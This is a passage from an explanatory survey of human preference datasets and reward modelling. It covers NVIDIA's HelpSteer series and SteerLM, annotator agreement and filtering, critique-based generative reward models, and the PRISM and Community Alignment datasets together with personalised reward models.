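- **Coherence:** whether it is clear, consistent and free of repetition.
- **Complexity:** whether its language would suit a child or an expert.
- **Verbosity:** whether it is brief or long-winded.

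In HelpSteer, higher scores are better for helpfulness, correctness and coherence. Complexity and verbosity only describe the reply, and the best level of each depends on who is asking.

Scale AI supplied about 200 annotators, all in the US. They had to pass an English assessment and a training course that ended with a test on 35 replies. Only one person scored each reply, without comparing it to the others. Four replies therefore needed four sets of scores, rather than the six judgments needed to compare every pair. But with one set of scores per reply, there is no way to measure how often annotators agreed.

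Separate scores have several uses that a single preference doesn't. Researchers can measure how other attributes relate to helpfulness, which had a correlation of 0.85 with correctness and 0.63 with coherence, but only about 0.25 with complexity and verbosity. A reward model that has to predict verbosity separately is also less likely to rate a reply highly just because it is long. A developer who wants shorter answers can change the weight given to verbosity without paying for new labels. Scores can also be used to remove bad examples from a training set, since they don't require a second reply for comparison.

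### Asking a model for particular scores

The scores also make it possible to train a model that takes requests for them. NVIDIA had introduced a method for this, SteerLM, earlier in 2023. Wang and colleagues applied it in three steps:

1. They trained one model to predict the attribute scores of any reply.
2. They used that model to score the replies in OpenAssistant's conversations.
3. They trained a chat model to imitate those conversations, with each reply's scores written into the prompt.

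The chat model is trained on replies labelled with their verbosity, so a user can ask the finished model for a verbosity of 1 or 4. Unlike in ordinary imitation, poor replies are also useful in this training, because they are labelled as poor. The original method also retrained the chat model on its own replies, but the team dropped this step because it added little.

Verbosity was easy to steer. Raising the requested score increased the average reply length from 422 to 1,125 characters. Complexity was harder to steer, and raising its score increased the reading level only from 8.5 to 9.1 US school grades. The difference could still be noticeable in single replies. When asked what gravity is, the model mentioned planets and tides at low complexity and the curvature of spacetime at high complexity.

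SteerLM also improved general quality. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 graded answers out of 10, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained with SteerLM scored 7.54. The same base model scored 7.21 after RLHF on HH-RLHF, which took five times as much compute, and 6.29 after training only to imitate OpenAssistant responses. In a blind test with 12 volunteers, the SteerLM model beat Meta's Llama 2 Chat in 57.5% of comparisons.

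The attributes were less separate than their names suggest. The team retrained the chat model several times, leaving out a different attribute each time. Leaving out correctness lowered the model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 0.561 to 0.547. Leaving out verbosity, coherence or complexity lowered it more, to 0.522 in the case of verbosity. The team concluded that SteerLM uses each attribute effectively, but these results don't show that the correctness attribute specifically controls correctness.

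Researchers still use both the method and the attributes. *Steerable by Design* (2026) compares a newer way of controlling replies with a SteerLM-style baseline. *ORBIT* (2026) tries to make replies more helpful, more coherent and shorter at once, without retraining the model. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) takes the five attributes from HelpSteer2, the next dataset in the series, and combines them in different ways to represent people with different preferences.

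### More annotators and a regression reward model

The original HelpSteer was poor training data for reward models. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) trained the same Llama 3 model on several datasets and tested each version on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs in which one reply is known to be better. The version trained on HelpSteer scored 66.1%, below those trained on HH-RLHF (73.9%) and OpenAssistant (79.1%).

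The team's early experiments suggested that agreement between annotators was crucial, so for HelpSteer2 at least three people scored every reply. If their helpfulness scores differed by more than two points, two more people scored the reply. Annotators scored the two replies to each prompt one after the other, which made it easier to judge them by the same standard. Scale AI supplied about 1,000 annotators. NVIDIA's own models wrote 86% of the replies, the open model Mixtral wrote 8%, and people wrote 6%.

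The team kept the three most similar sets of scores for each reply. It then dropped about 10% of the samples because their helpfulness scores were still more than two points apart. Together with the vendor's own checks, these steps removed about half of all annotations. The remaining dataset had 10,681 prompts with two replies each.

Agreement between annotators rose at each stage. It is measured with a weighted Cohen's kappa that penalizes the square of the gap between two scores, so a four-point disagreement counts sixteen times as much as a one-point disagreement.

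| Attribute | First scores | After clearer rules and removal of outliers | After dropping disputed samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Correctness | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Coherence | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Complexity | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Verbosity | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

Some of the improvement in agreement is real, because the team settled questions such as whether coherence covers earlier turns in a conversation, and the vendor removed unreliable annotators. But some of it comes from deleting the scores that disagreed, and the figures don't separate the two. Agreement on coherence stayed low, probably because the average coherence score was 3.6 out of 4, and kappa tends to be low when nearly everything gets the same score.

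To train a reward model on these scores, the team used regression, which means predicting the numbers themselves. The model has five outputs, and training minimizes the squared error:

loss = (predicted score − human score)², averaged over the five attributes

If annotators gave a reply 3 for helpfulness and the model predicted 2.2, the squared error for that attribute is 0.64. The predictions are on the annotators' scale, so unlike a Bradley–Terry score, a 4 means a very good reply whatever the prompt.

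Llama 3 trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8% on RewardBench, nearly ten points more than when trained on OpenAssistant. A 340-billion-parameter NVIDIA model scored 92.0%, the best result on the leaderboard in June 2024. Both models used only about 10,000 pairs of replies, compared with 169,000 in HH-RLHF.

For RLHF, the team combined three of the predictions into one score: 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence. It chose these weights because they best separated the good and bad replies in RewardBench. If the reported RewardBench scores use the same weights, they slightly overstate the model's performance.

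In HelpSteer2, the correlation between helpfulness and correctness rose to 0.94, so the two scores carry almost the same information. HelpSteer2 suggests this is because nearly all replies from newer models are coherent, so their helpfulness depends on their accuracy.

The same paper introduced SteerLM 2.0. The original method never checked whether the chat model's replies had the scores it had been asked for. The new version starts from the probabilities an ideal model would have, where x is the prompt, y a reply and a the requested scores:

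P(y | a, x) ∝ P(a | x, y) × P(y | x)

The last term is the chance that an ordinary chat model would write the reply. The term before it, which comes from the reward model, is the chance that the reply has the requested scores. Suppose the ordinary chat model is equally likely to write either of two replies, and the reward model gives one a 60% chance of matching the request and the other 20%. The ideal model would write the first reply three times as often as the second. The team sampled ten replies to each of 20,000 prompts and trained the chat model towards these proportions. After two rounds, its MT-Bench score rose from 8.17 to 8.28, but its ArenaHard score didn't improve.

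### Comparisons with a strength and a reason

HelpSteer2's annotators had also compared the two replies after scoring them, but NVIDIA did not release these comparisons until October 2024, in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024). The scale runs from −3 (the first reply is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero because the team wanted annotators to look for small differences instead of calling a tie. Annotators could also reject both replies as invalid, and they explained each choice in writing. The team believed this was the first open, general-purpose preference dataset with human-written reasons.

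The comparisons picked up differences that the scores had missed. Among pairs with equal helpfulness scores, 45.5% still had a consistent winner. Overall, the preference had a correlation of 0.90 with the gap in helpfulness scores. The same people gave the scores and preferences in one sitting, so the agreement between them is weak evidence that either is accurate.

An ordinary Bradley–Terry loss ignores the strength of a preference. Meta had used it for Llama 2 by adding a margin, m, which is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". NVIDIA's team proposed multiplying by m instead:

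margin loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)

scaled loss = −m × log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

For a reply that annotators called much better, the three losses compare as follows:

| Lead of the chosen reply | Ordinary loss | Margin loss | Scaled loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.02 |

For a pair labelled "much better", the margin loss pushes the model to separate the two scores by at least three points, although the label doesn't specify the size of the gap. The scaled loss has the same effect as showing the model the pair three times, so strong preferences count for more without any assumption about how far apart the scores should be.

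Because the same replies now had both scores and comparisons, the team could test which was better for training. All these models started from Llama 3.1 70B:

| Training data and method | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| All five attribute scores, regression | 92.4% |
| Helpfulness scores only, regression | 93.0% |
| Comparisons, ordinary loss | 91.5% |
| Comparisons, margin loss | 91.5% |
| Comparisons, scaled loss | 92.7% |
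| Helpfulness scores, then comparisons with scaled loss | 93.7% |

The best rating-based and comparison-based models were 0.3 points apart, too little to matter on fewer than 3,000 pairs. Wang and colleagues concluded that the format matters less than using all the information in it, including the strength of each preference. Using both formats together worked slightly better than using either alone, and a further adjustment to the model's weights raised the score to 94.1%.

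RewardBench has since become much less useful for such comparisons. By 2025 the best models scored above 95%, and NVIDIA's researchers had stopped using it. They pointed out that its correct and incorrect mathematics answers are formatted differently, and that GPT-4 had chosen the preferred answers in some of the harder pairs. The table suggests that the methods were about equally good in 2024, but it is weak evidence for ranking them.

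Regression models' scores mostly stay between 0 and 4, so a developer can discard every reply that scores below 3. The best Bradley–Terry model's scores ran from −33.5 to 2.7, with no comparable cut-off.

The written reasons did not improve results at first. The team trained a model to write an explanation and then name the better reply, and it scored 88.1%, while the same kind of model trained only to name the better reply scored 90.0%. The team warned that this might not hold for a larger dataset or one with more structured explanations.

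### HelpSteer3 and NVIDIA's account of the field

In March 2025 NVIDIA released HelpSteer3, which includes written feedback on replies and edited versions of them. Annotators wrote 50 to 250 words on how helpful each reply was, without mentioning the other reply in the pair. Developers can use the feedback to train a model that criticizes drafts, and the edits to train one that revises them.

A set of comparisons followed for the same prompts and replies. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, place it at the end of a history of general-purpose preference data in three generations:

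- **2022 to early 2023:** HH-RLHF and OpenAssistant, with replies from weak models or volunteers and limited checks on quality.
- **Late 2023:** UltraFeedback and Nectar, which replaced human annotators with GPT-4, and HelpSteer, which kept them but trained and checked them more carefully.
- **Late 2024:** Skywork-Preference and INF-ORM-Preference, which combined the best of the existing datasets, and HelpSteer2-Preference, which used several annotators for each pair.

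In NVIDIA's account, the quality of these datasets improved steadily while their variety lagged behind. Of the datasets it includes, only OpenAssistant covered languages other than English. The account is fair within its scope, but NVIDIA measures progress by what it was working on and leaves out Chatbot Arena, whose releases are also multilingual.

HelpSteer3-Preference has 40,476 samples in four subsets:

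| Subset | Samples | Vendor | Extra requirement for annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | Scale AI | None |
| STEM | 4,918 | Scale AI | A degree in a relevant subject |
| Code | 8,857 | Scale AI | Experience as a software engineer |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | Translated | Fluency in the language |

The pool of more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions is far less American than before. The US supplied 57% of annotators for the General subset but only 25% for Code, where India and Egypt supplied another 35%. The Code subset covers 14 programming languages, with Python at 38%, and the Multilingual subset covers 13 human languages, with Chinese at 30%. No sample combines the two, so there are no coding questions in Korean, for example.

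The replies came from 17 models that were popular in August 2024, from companies including Mistral, Google and Microsoft. The models ranged from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma to NVIDIA's own 340-billion-parameter model. In longer conversations, the team replaced ChatGPT's earlier turns with text from these models. A user's follow-up may therefore respond to text that was removed, though the team checked about a hundred conversations and found this was rare.

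The instructions were far more detailed than Anthropic's for HH-RLHF. Annotators had to rank replies by overall helpfulness first, then correctness, then clarity. They could use length and complexity only to break ties, and if two replies still seemed equal, they were to slightly prefer the shorter one. A rating of "much better" required a gap of at least two points in helpfulness. Annotators could check facts with a search engine but could not use a language model. They had to skip requests for medical, legal or financial advice, along with anything unsafe, so a model can learn little about those from the dataset.

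The annotators also wrote one or two sentences in English to explain each choice. These explanations average 215 characters, less than half the length of those in HelpSteer2-Preference. About half contain a word related to correctness, such as "accurate" or "missing".

### How the filtering works

Three to five people compared each pair independently. The team then turned their labels into one:

1. Drop the sample if anyone said that neither reply was valid.
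2. If there are more than three labels, keep the three that are closest together.
3. Drop the sample if the highest and lowest of those three are more than two points apart.
4. Average the three and round to the nearest whole number.

| Labels | Three closest | Gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3, −1, 2, 2, 3 | 2, 2, 3 | 1 | Average 2.33, released as 2 |
| −3, −1, 2, 3 | −1, 2, 3 | 4 | Dropped |
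| −1, −1, 1 | −1, −1, 1 | 2 | Average −0.33, released as 0 |

In the first row, two of the five annotators preferred the other reply, and one of them thought it was much better. The final label is the same as if all five had chosen 2. Samples like the one in the third row stay in the release as ties, but the team left them out when training reward models.

The third step cannot remove a sample that has five labels, because at least three of them must be on the same side of zero, and labels on the same side are never more than two points apart. Recruiting extra annotators for a disputed pair therefore makes the filter more likely to keep it, but with the dispute hidden. This may be reasonable if the minority made mistakes, but if the two groups wanted different things, the filter deletes the evidence of that. NVIDIA has separately released disagreements from HelpSteer2.

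Wang and colleagues attribute the dataset's high reported agreement, a weighted kappa of 0.89, partly to the removal of outliers and disputed samples. The figure therefore describes only the labels that remained after filtering, and it would be high almost regardless of how the annotators labelled. If three people labelled every pair at random, about 28% of the pairs would pass the filter, and their kappa would be roughly 0.8.

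HelpSteer2-Preference gives a better idea of how much annotators agree, because it reports kappa before filtering as well as after. Kappa was 0.489 before filtering, 0.843 after filtering and 0.878 after ties were also removed. The filter removed only about 10% of samples, so the annotators did far better than chance, but 0.489 is still only moderate agreement. HelpSteer3-Preference compares its own kappa of 0.89 with the earlier 0.878, but it isn't clear that the two figures are comparable, because the sample counts beside both include ties.

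### Two vendors with different habits

Scale AI's annotators tended to give firm judgments on this dataset, and their labels for the General, STEM and Code subsets cluster around −2 and 2. Translated's annotators, who labelled the Multilingual subset, hedged more, and their labels have a single peak around zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to be more decisive, or that the Multilingual prompts may have been easier because they came from ShareGPT, an older collection of ChatGPT conversations.

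Neither explanation fits all the data by itself:

| Labels | Vendor | Main source of prompts | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| General and STEM | Scale AI | WildChat, a newer collection | Two peaks |
| Code | Scale AI | ShareGPT | Two peaks |
| Multilingual | Translated | ShareGPT | One peak near zero |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Scale AI | ShareGPT | One peak near zero |

Code has two peaks even though its prompts are older, while HelpSteer2-Preference has only one despite coming from Scale AI. The vendor's practices may have changed between the two projects, or the newer replies may have differed more in quality.

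The cause matters because the scaled loss weights each pair by its preference strength. If one vendor's annotators say "better" where the other's would say "slightly better", their pairs count twice as much in training for no good reason. Rescaling the strengths within each subset could reduce the problem.

### What the reward models achieved

The team tested its reward models on two benchmarks. In RM-Bench, GPT-4o writes a good reply and then a copy with an error in it, sometimes only one word long, and people check both. JudgeBench pairs correct and incorrect answers to hard questions on general knowledge, logic, mathematics and code. The paper's headline results are 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, but they come from two different models:

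| Training data | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Multilingual only | 82.4% | 69.4% |
| General, STEM and Code | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| All four subsets | 78.5% | 68.9% |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 77.3% | 68.6% |
| Best earlier reward model | 70.1% | 64.3% |

The first four rows use the same base model, Llama 3.3 70B. The paper describes a gain of about ten points over earlier reward models, but only about five come from the new data. Llama 3.3 70B trained on the older HelpSteer2-Preference data already beat the earlier records.

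A model trained on all the subsets scored lower on both benchmarks than one trained on the English subsets alone. The team traced this to conflicting style preferences in the mixed data. The model trained on Multilingual data was much less influenced by length and formatting, which helped it on RM-Bench's hardest pairs, where the wrong answer looks more polished.

Training on specialized data didn't always improve results in that specialty. A model trained only on the Code subset scored 54.8% on JudgeBench's coding questions, close to chance. Those questions test only whether the code works, whereas NVIDIA had asked annotators to consider comments and coding style as well.

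These results were the best for conventional reward models in May 2025, but may not be now. The same paper reports higher scores from generative reward models, which write an analysis before giving a score. The best of these reached 85.5% on RM-Bench and 78.6% on JudgeBench when its scores were averaged over 32 attempts. Each attempt took over a hundred times as much computing as a conventional score, which makes generative reward models hard to use in RLHF.

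### Training on the written reasons

The usual way to train a generative reward model is to reward it whenever it picks the reply that people preferred. With only two replies to choose from, the model can often be right for a bad reason. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, measured this by comparing models' critiques with the human ones in HelpSteer3, counting a critique as flawed if it didn't match the human one. When Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the right reply, its critique was flawed 26% of the time. The figure was 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter model built for the task. Some of these critiques may have made a valid point that the annotator had left out.

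In one of the paper's examples, a user wants a comforting message for a friend who has lost a job. The human annotator's critique is that one reply plays down the friend's pain with forced cheerfulness. A model could pick the other reply because of a trivial point about wording, and ordinary training would reward it just as much as if it had picked that reply for the annotator's reason.

The researchers, at Alibaba, changed the reward to take account of the critique:

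- −1 if the output is in the wrong format
- 0 if the model picks the wrong reply
- 1 if it picks the right reply but its critique doesn't match the human one
- 1 + λ if it picks the right reply and the critique matches, where λ is between 0 and 1.

To decide whether two critiques match, GPT-5 mini extracts the main points of each and measures the overlap. This method was right 86% of the time on 49 samples that the researchers had judged themselves. When GPT-5 mini was asked directly whether a critique was sound, without a human critique for comparison, it was right only 49% of the time.

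Alibaba trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer3, with and without the extra reward. After about 70 training steps, the versions that used human critiques were more accurate on unseen HelpSteer3 pairs, and they stayed ahead. NVIDIA had found the opposite in 2024, but its model had to imitate the annotators' explanations word by word, while Alibaba's models wrote their own and were rewarded for making the same main points.

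Few preference datasets have human critiques, so the researchers trained a second model to predict the extra reward for pairs without them. It learned from the pairs with critiques and kept learning as the reward model changed. The results were about as good as with human critiques for every pair.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, published in October 2026, get more detail out of each critique. They use 12,000 HelpSteer3 examples with human critiques and 48,000 pairs from other datasets, including HH-RLHF and LitBench, that have only labels. One model learns from the human critiques to write a checklist of the points that a good critique of a given pair should make. Another marks each point as matched (m), missing (u) or incorrect (e), and the critique's score is:

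score = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

A critique that gets three of five points right, omits one and misstates one scores 6/9, or 0.67. If it had omitted both of those last two points, it would have scored 0.75, so misstating a point lowers the score more than omitting it. As in the Alibaba method, the score counts only when the model has picked the right reply.

The checklist also helps when every attempt at a pair is wrong. In ordinary training, the model learns nothing from such a pair because all the attempts earn the same reward. EnGRICH has the model revise one attempt using the checklist, without showing it which reply people preferred. If the model then picks the right reply, the revision replaces the failed attempt, and the model can learn from the difference in reward.

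Li and colleagues tested the method with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. Both improved on all seven benchmarks, including RM-Bench, and did better overall than versions trained with Alibaba's method. One benchmark was HelpSteer3's own test data, where training on HelpSteer3 critiques is an advantage, but the other six cover different data.

Both projects use a language model to interpret the human critiques before they affect training. In Alibaba's method, GPT-5 mini judges the overlap, and for EnGRICH, a larger Qwen model turns the critiques into the first checklists. If either model misinterprets an annotator's objection, the reward model learns that error.

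## How PRISM and Community Alignment link ratings to the people who gave them

HelpSteer's labels merge the judgments of several annotators, HH-RLHF has no field for the worker who made a choice, and Chatbot Arena's releases identify voters by an anonymous number at most. Data like this can show that, say, 60% of people preferred a reply, but not whether the other 40% were mostly older, more religious or from another country. A reward model trained on it learns an average of people's preferences, and nobody can check which groups' preferences that average leaves out.

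PRISM, from a team led by the University of Oxford, and Meta's Community Alignment both link each person's judgments to an anonymous ID and a profile of that person.

### From survey to conversation in PRISM

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people through Prolific, a website for paid research studies, in November and December 2023. Participants earned £9 an hour and took 70 minutes on average.

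PRISM's participants began by filling in a survey. They described their experience with language models, wrote instructions for how an AI should behave, and used sliders to rate how much they cared about qualities such as factual accuracy, creativity and safety. They described their own values in a few sentences and gave their age, gender, education, ethnicity, religion and country.

The survey answers alone show that people agree on the importance of factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness, which had average scores of 86 to 89 out of 100. The importance of a model reflecting the user's values averaged only 54, with answers spread widely on both sides.

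Participants then had about six live conversations each, which worked as follows:

1. The participant chose a conversation type and wrote an opening prompt.
2. Up to four different models replied. The participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 but hid the number, so that people wouldn't try to match their earlier scores.
3. The conversation continued with the highest-rated model, which gave two replies at each later turn. The participant rated both.
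4. At the end, the participant rated the chosen model's first reply on several qualities, said how much each quality had influenced the choice, and wrote some feedback on the whole conversation.

PRISM asked participants to hold two conversations of each of three types. In unguided conversations, they could talk about anything. In values-guided ones, they raised something important to them, such as work, family, religion or politics. In controversy-guided ones, they picked a subject on which people in their community or country disagree. The team did not define a good reply, because they wanted to record disagreement instead of training it away.

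Ratings contain more information than choices. Scores of 90, 88, 30 and 25 show two good replies and two bad ones, while a ranking shows only their order. Four different scores at an opening turn yield six preference pairs, while the two replies at a later turn yield one. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) extracted about 57,900 pairs from PRISM for *What do Reward Models Memorize?* At least two-thirds of these pairs must come from opening turns, since PRISM has only about 19,000 later turns.

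| PRISM | Number |
|---|---|
| People who completed the survey | 1,500 |
| People who also had conversations | 1,396 |
| Countries of birth | 75 |
| Countries of residence | 38 |
| Conversations | 8,011 |
| Unguided | 3,113 |
| Values guided | 2,460 |
| Controversy guided | 2,438 |
| Rated replies | 68,371 |
| Models | 21 (12 commercial, 9 open) |

The team told every model to keep its replies to 50 words. This reduced participants' effort and the influence of length on their ratings, but the dataset is therefore of little use for studying how people rate long answers.

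### Who the participants represent

PRISM recruited about 300 people each in the UK and the US, matched to census figures for age, gender and ethnicity. In the rest of the world, it ran 33 separate country studies, dividing participant places about equally among regions and balancing men and women where possible.

This is a much more deliberate sample than those behind HH-RLHF and OpenAssistant. But it was matched only on age, gender and ethnicity, and people who do online studies for money may differ from their neighbours in other ways. Even on the matched traits, Kirk and colleagues found some skew afterwards and could correct only part of it.

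Participants outside the UK and the US had to speak English and have a Prolific account, so they are unlikely to be typical of their countries. There were about 900 of them across 33 studies, an average of 27 per country, which is far too few to compare, say, Chileans with Mexicans. PRISM as a whole still skews white, Western and educated.

### Who discusses what

Kirk and colleagues used the profiles for three case studies, first examining whether different people raise different subjects. They used software to group the opening prompts by meaning into 22 topics, which left 30% unassigned.

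The conversation type strongly affected the topics of prompts. Controversy-guided prompts were often about abortion, gender or the Israel–Palestine conflict, and values-guided prompts were often about relationships, jobs or religion. Unguided prompts tended to be about recipes, travel and popular culture.

Personal background mattered less. For each topic, the team estimated how much belonging to a group changed a person's chance of raising it, after adjusting for conversation type. About 11% of these effects were statistically significant, at a threshold where chance would produce about 1%. Women and non-binary people discussed gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men. Older people discussed elections and travel more than younger people, and Americans asked about abortion more than people from any other region.

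PRISM participants from different backgrounds asked many of the same questions. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious participants wrote the prompts in one cluster about whether God exists. People's preferences differed even within such clusters, so the variation in preferences isn't only due to people asking different questions.

### How the ranking of models depends on the sample

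The next case study ranked the 21 models using 6,669 conversations from 1,246 people, with equal numbers of each conversation type. The method, which resembles Google's original way of ranking web pages, ranks a model highly if it tends to beat other highly ranked models.

Cohere's Command came first overall and Google's PaLM 2 second, but PaLM 2 fell four places among US participants. Llama 2 7B fell seven places in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven in Africa. Rankings also varied by subject. Zephyr 7B, a small open model, did well on controversial subjects but not in unguided conversations, while Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern.

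Some of this movement is noise. When the team repeatedly drew 100 participants at random, the top ten models' scores were close together and varied a good deal between draws. A seven-place move in one region is therefore weak evidence of a regional preference.

The contrast with Chatbot Arena is firmer. OpenAI's models did significantly worse in PRISM than in Arena's data, and open models such as Zephyr did significantly better. PRISM's conversations include more politics and religion and much less code, and its participants differ from Arena's, so it's hard to say which difference matters most. The 50-word limit may also have put models that do best with longer responses at a disadvantage.

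A small invented example shows how the make-up of a sample can reverse a ranking. Two groups rate models A and B, and everyone within a group agrees:

| Who gives the ratings | Mean rating of A | Mean rating of B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 only | 80 | 60 | A |
| Group 2 only | 50 | 65 | B |
| 70% group 1, 30% group 2 | 71 | 61.5 | A |
| 30% group 1, 70% group 2 | 59 | 63.5 | B |

Nobody's opinion changes between the last two rows. The winner switches when group 1's share falls below about 43%.

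The result also depends on how the ratings are combined. If group 1 makes up 45% of the sample, A has the higher mean rating even though 55% of people prefer B, because group 1 rates A 20 points higher while group 2 rates B only 15 points higher. That may be fair if group 1 feels more strongly, but its members may just spread their ratings over more of the slider.

### Whose welfare a choice of model serves

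In the last case study, Kirk and colleagues simulated a panel choosing one model for everybody. The panel picked the model it rated highest on average. The team then measured how well that model suited a wider population by its mean rating and by how often people who saw its reply chose it as the best.

Some panels were random draws of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from the census-matched US or UK sample. Others had 100 people who were all men, all white or all aged 45 or over.

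Smaller random panels were more likely to pick a model that people liked less. In the US, all-male panels served the population worse than mixed panels of the same size. All-white panels did better than mixed panels for the population as a whole but worse for non-white people.

No model suited everyone. The best model for the US was the favourite only 45% of the time when people saw it alongside up to three others, compared with about 25% expected from random picking.

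### What self-chosen topics make hard to compare

PRISM's participants rated replies to their own questions, so a difference between groups' ratings can come from the questions they asked. Kirk's team give the example of men asking more about aliens, a subject GPT-4 handles poorly. Men would then give GPT-4 lower ratings even if their tastes were the same as women's. Researchers can compare people who raised similar subjects, but this leaves much smaller groups, and those participants will usually have seen replies from different models.

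Some methods need several people's opinions of the same replies. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) couldn't use PRISM as it was, because different users hadn't judged the same prompts. It used language models to play the part of users and add 50 simulated preferences for each prompt. These preferences fill the gap, but they are a model's guesses about people, so using them gives up much of the reason for choosing PRISM.

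A person might give a different rating on another day. The human-written and model-written parts of the dataset also have different licences.

### Community Alignment

Meta's Community Alignment dataset fills several of these gaps. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, hired 3,603 annotators in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India through a data-labelling company. The annotators worked in English, French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi, and earned $28 to $90 an hour, depending on their country and education.

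At each turn in Community Alignment, an annotator saw four replies and picked one. Meta supplied some of the opening prompts so that many people could judge the same replies. Annotators wrote the other opening prompts and all the follow-up messages. Conversations lasted two to four turns.

In Community Alignment, each choice among four replies yields three preference pairs, because the annotator preferred the chosen reply to each of the others. The full dataset would therefore yield about 700,000 pairs. Unlike PRISM's ratings, a choice doesn't show how the other three replies compare or how strong the preference was.

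| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Sets of replies judged | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Share not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Median conversations per annotator | 6 | 26 |
| People in subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity | 473, in the US and UK | 2,215, in all five countries |
| People judging the same prompt | 1 | At least 10, for 2,582 prompts |
| Written feedback | On whole conversations | On 44% of choices |

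Community Alignment's most useful addition is probably its set of shared prompts. When ten people with known backgrounds choose among the same four replies, differences in their choices can't come from the prompt. Meta's team calls it the first preference dataset with several annotators per prompt. That overlooks HelpSteer2, although HelpSteer2's designers used the overlap to remove disagreement between annotators, while Meta's team used it to measure that disagreement.

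Zhang and colleagues call their subsets "balanced" rather than "representative" because they match only age, gender and ethnicity. Community Alignment covers five countries, compared with PRISM's 75, but has enough people in each for comparisons within that country.

### Why ordinary replies are too alike

The team mainly argues that a dataset needs varied replies as well as a better sample of people. Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, while others would prefer a secular one. If all four replies are secular, a religious annotator still has to pick one, and the data won't show what they wanted.

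To find out how common this is, the team used two scales from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression values (individual autonomy).

The polling company YouGov surveyed a nationally representative sample in each of the five countries, 15,000 people in total. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel advice or help with writing. Every prompt had four replies: two leaning towards opposite ends of a scale, one balanced, and one ordinary reply from Meta's Llama 3.3. People's choices varied widely within every country.

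The models varied much less than people did. When 21 models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their replies leaned towards secular and self-expression values, and the range of those replies included only 41% of people's scores. But the main analysis leaves out every case where someone picked the ordinary Llama reply, so it may understate how well the models suited people.

Datasets usually get their candidate replies by running a model several times, with a setting called temperature that controls how random its choice of words is. Raising the temperature changed the wording of the replies but didn't reliably change the values they expressed. Of the sets of four replies produced this way, only 15% had at least one traditional reply, and 30% had at least one that favoured survival values.

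To solve this, the team has one model write all four replies together, so that it can make each different from the rest. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because each reply makes another of the same kind less likely. The instruction can be as simple as "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." This method raised the two figures to 60% and 53%, even though the instruction didn't name the values.

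Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the extra variety helps training. They compared three sets of replies to PRISM's opening prompts: the originals from 21 models, ordinary replies from one Llama model, and varied replies from the same model. In each set, GPT-4o marked which reply better fitted a given value, and the team trained models to prefer replies that fit that value.

Models trained on either set of ordinary replies beat the untrained ones only about half the time, no better than chance. Those trained on the varied replies won about 70–90% of the time. Because GPT-4o both labelled the data and judged the results, the experiment shows that a consistent preference is easier to learn from varied replies, but it does not show whether real people's less consistent preferences become as easy to learn.

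Community Alignment uses this method for three of the four replies to each opening prompt, and the fourth is an ordinary Llama reply. Annotators therefore mostly judge replies a model wouldn't normally give, so a developer who wants to know which of two typical answers people prefer may learn more from PRISM or Chatbot Arena.

### How personalised reward models work

A pooled reward model gives a reply the same score for every reader, while a personalised one can use each person's past choices or profile to score it differently.

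Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, do this by training several scoring functions that everyone shares and giving each person their own set of weights. The weights add up to one:

r_person(reply) = w₁ r₁(reply) + w₂ r₂(reply) + … + w_B r_B(reply)

Suppose two functions score each reply. Reply A scores 3 on the first and 0 on the second, while reply B scores 1 and 2. A person with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 gives A a total of 2.4 and B 1.2, and so prefers A. A person with the opposite weights gives A 0.6 and B 1.8, and so prefers B. Only the weights have to be learned for a new user, so a few examples may be enough.

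Another approach is to give the reward model a short written description of the person along with the replies. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to guess why the person made each past choice, keeps the guesses that help predict other choices, and turns them into this description.

The model in *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) writes a new description and scoring guide for each prompt, because the same person may want a brief answer while driving and an expressive one in casual conversation. It can also write several scoring guides and average the results, and can use guides from people with similar tastes.

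### What personalising gains on PRISM

The results range from a loss of about one percentage point, which is within the margin of error, to a gain of ten. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) found no change in accuracy.

| Study | Test pairs from PRISM | Pooled accuracy | Personalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bose and colleagues | From people not used in training | 61.0% | 71.0% |
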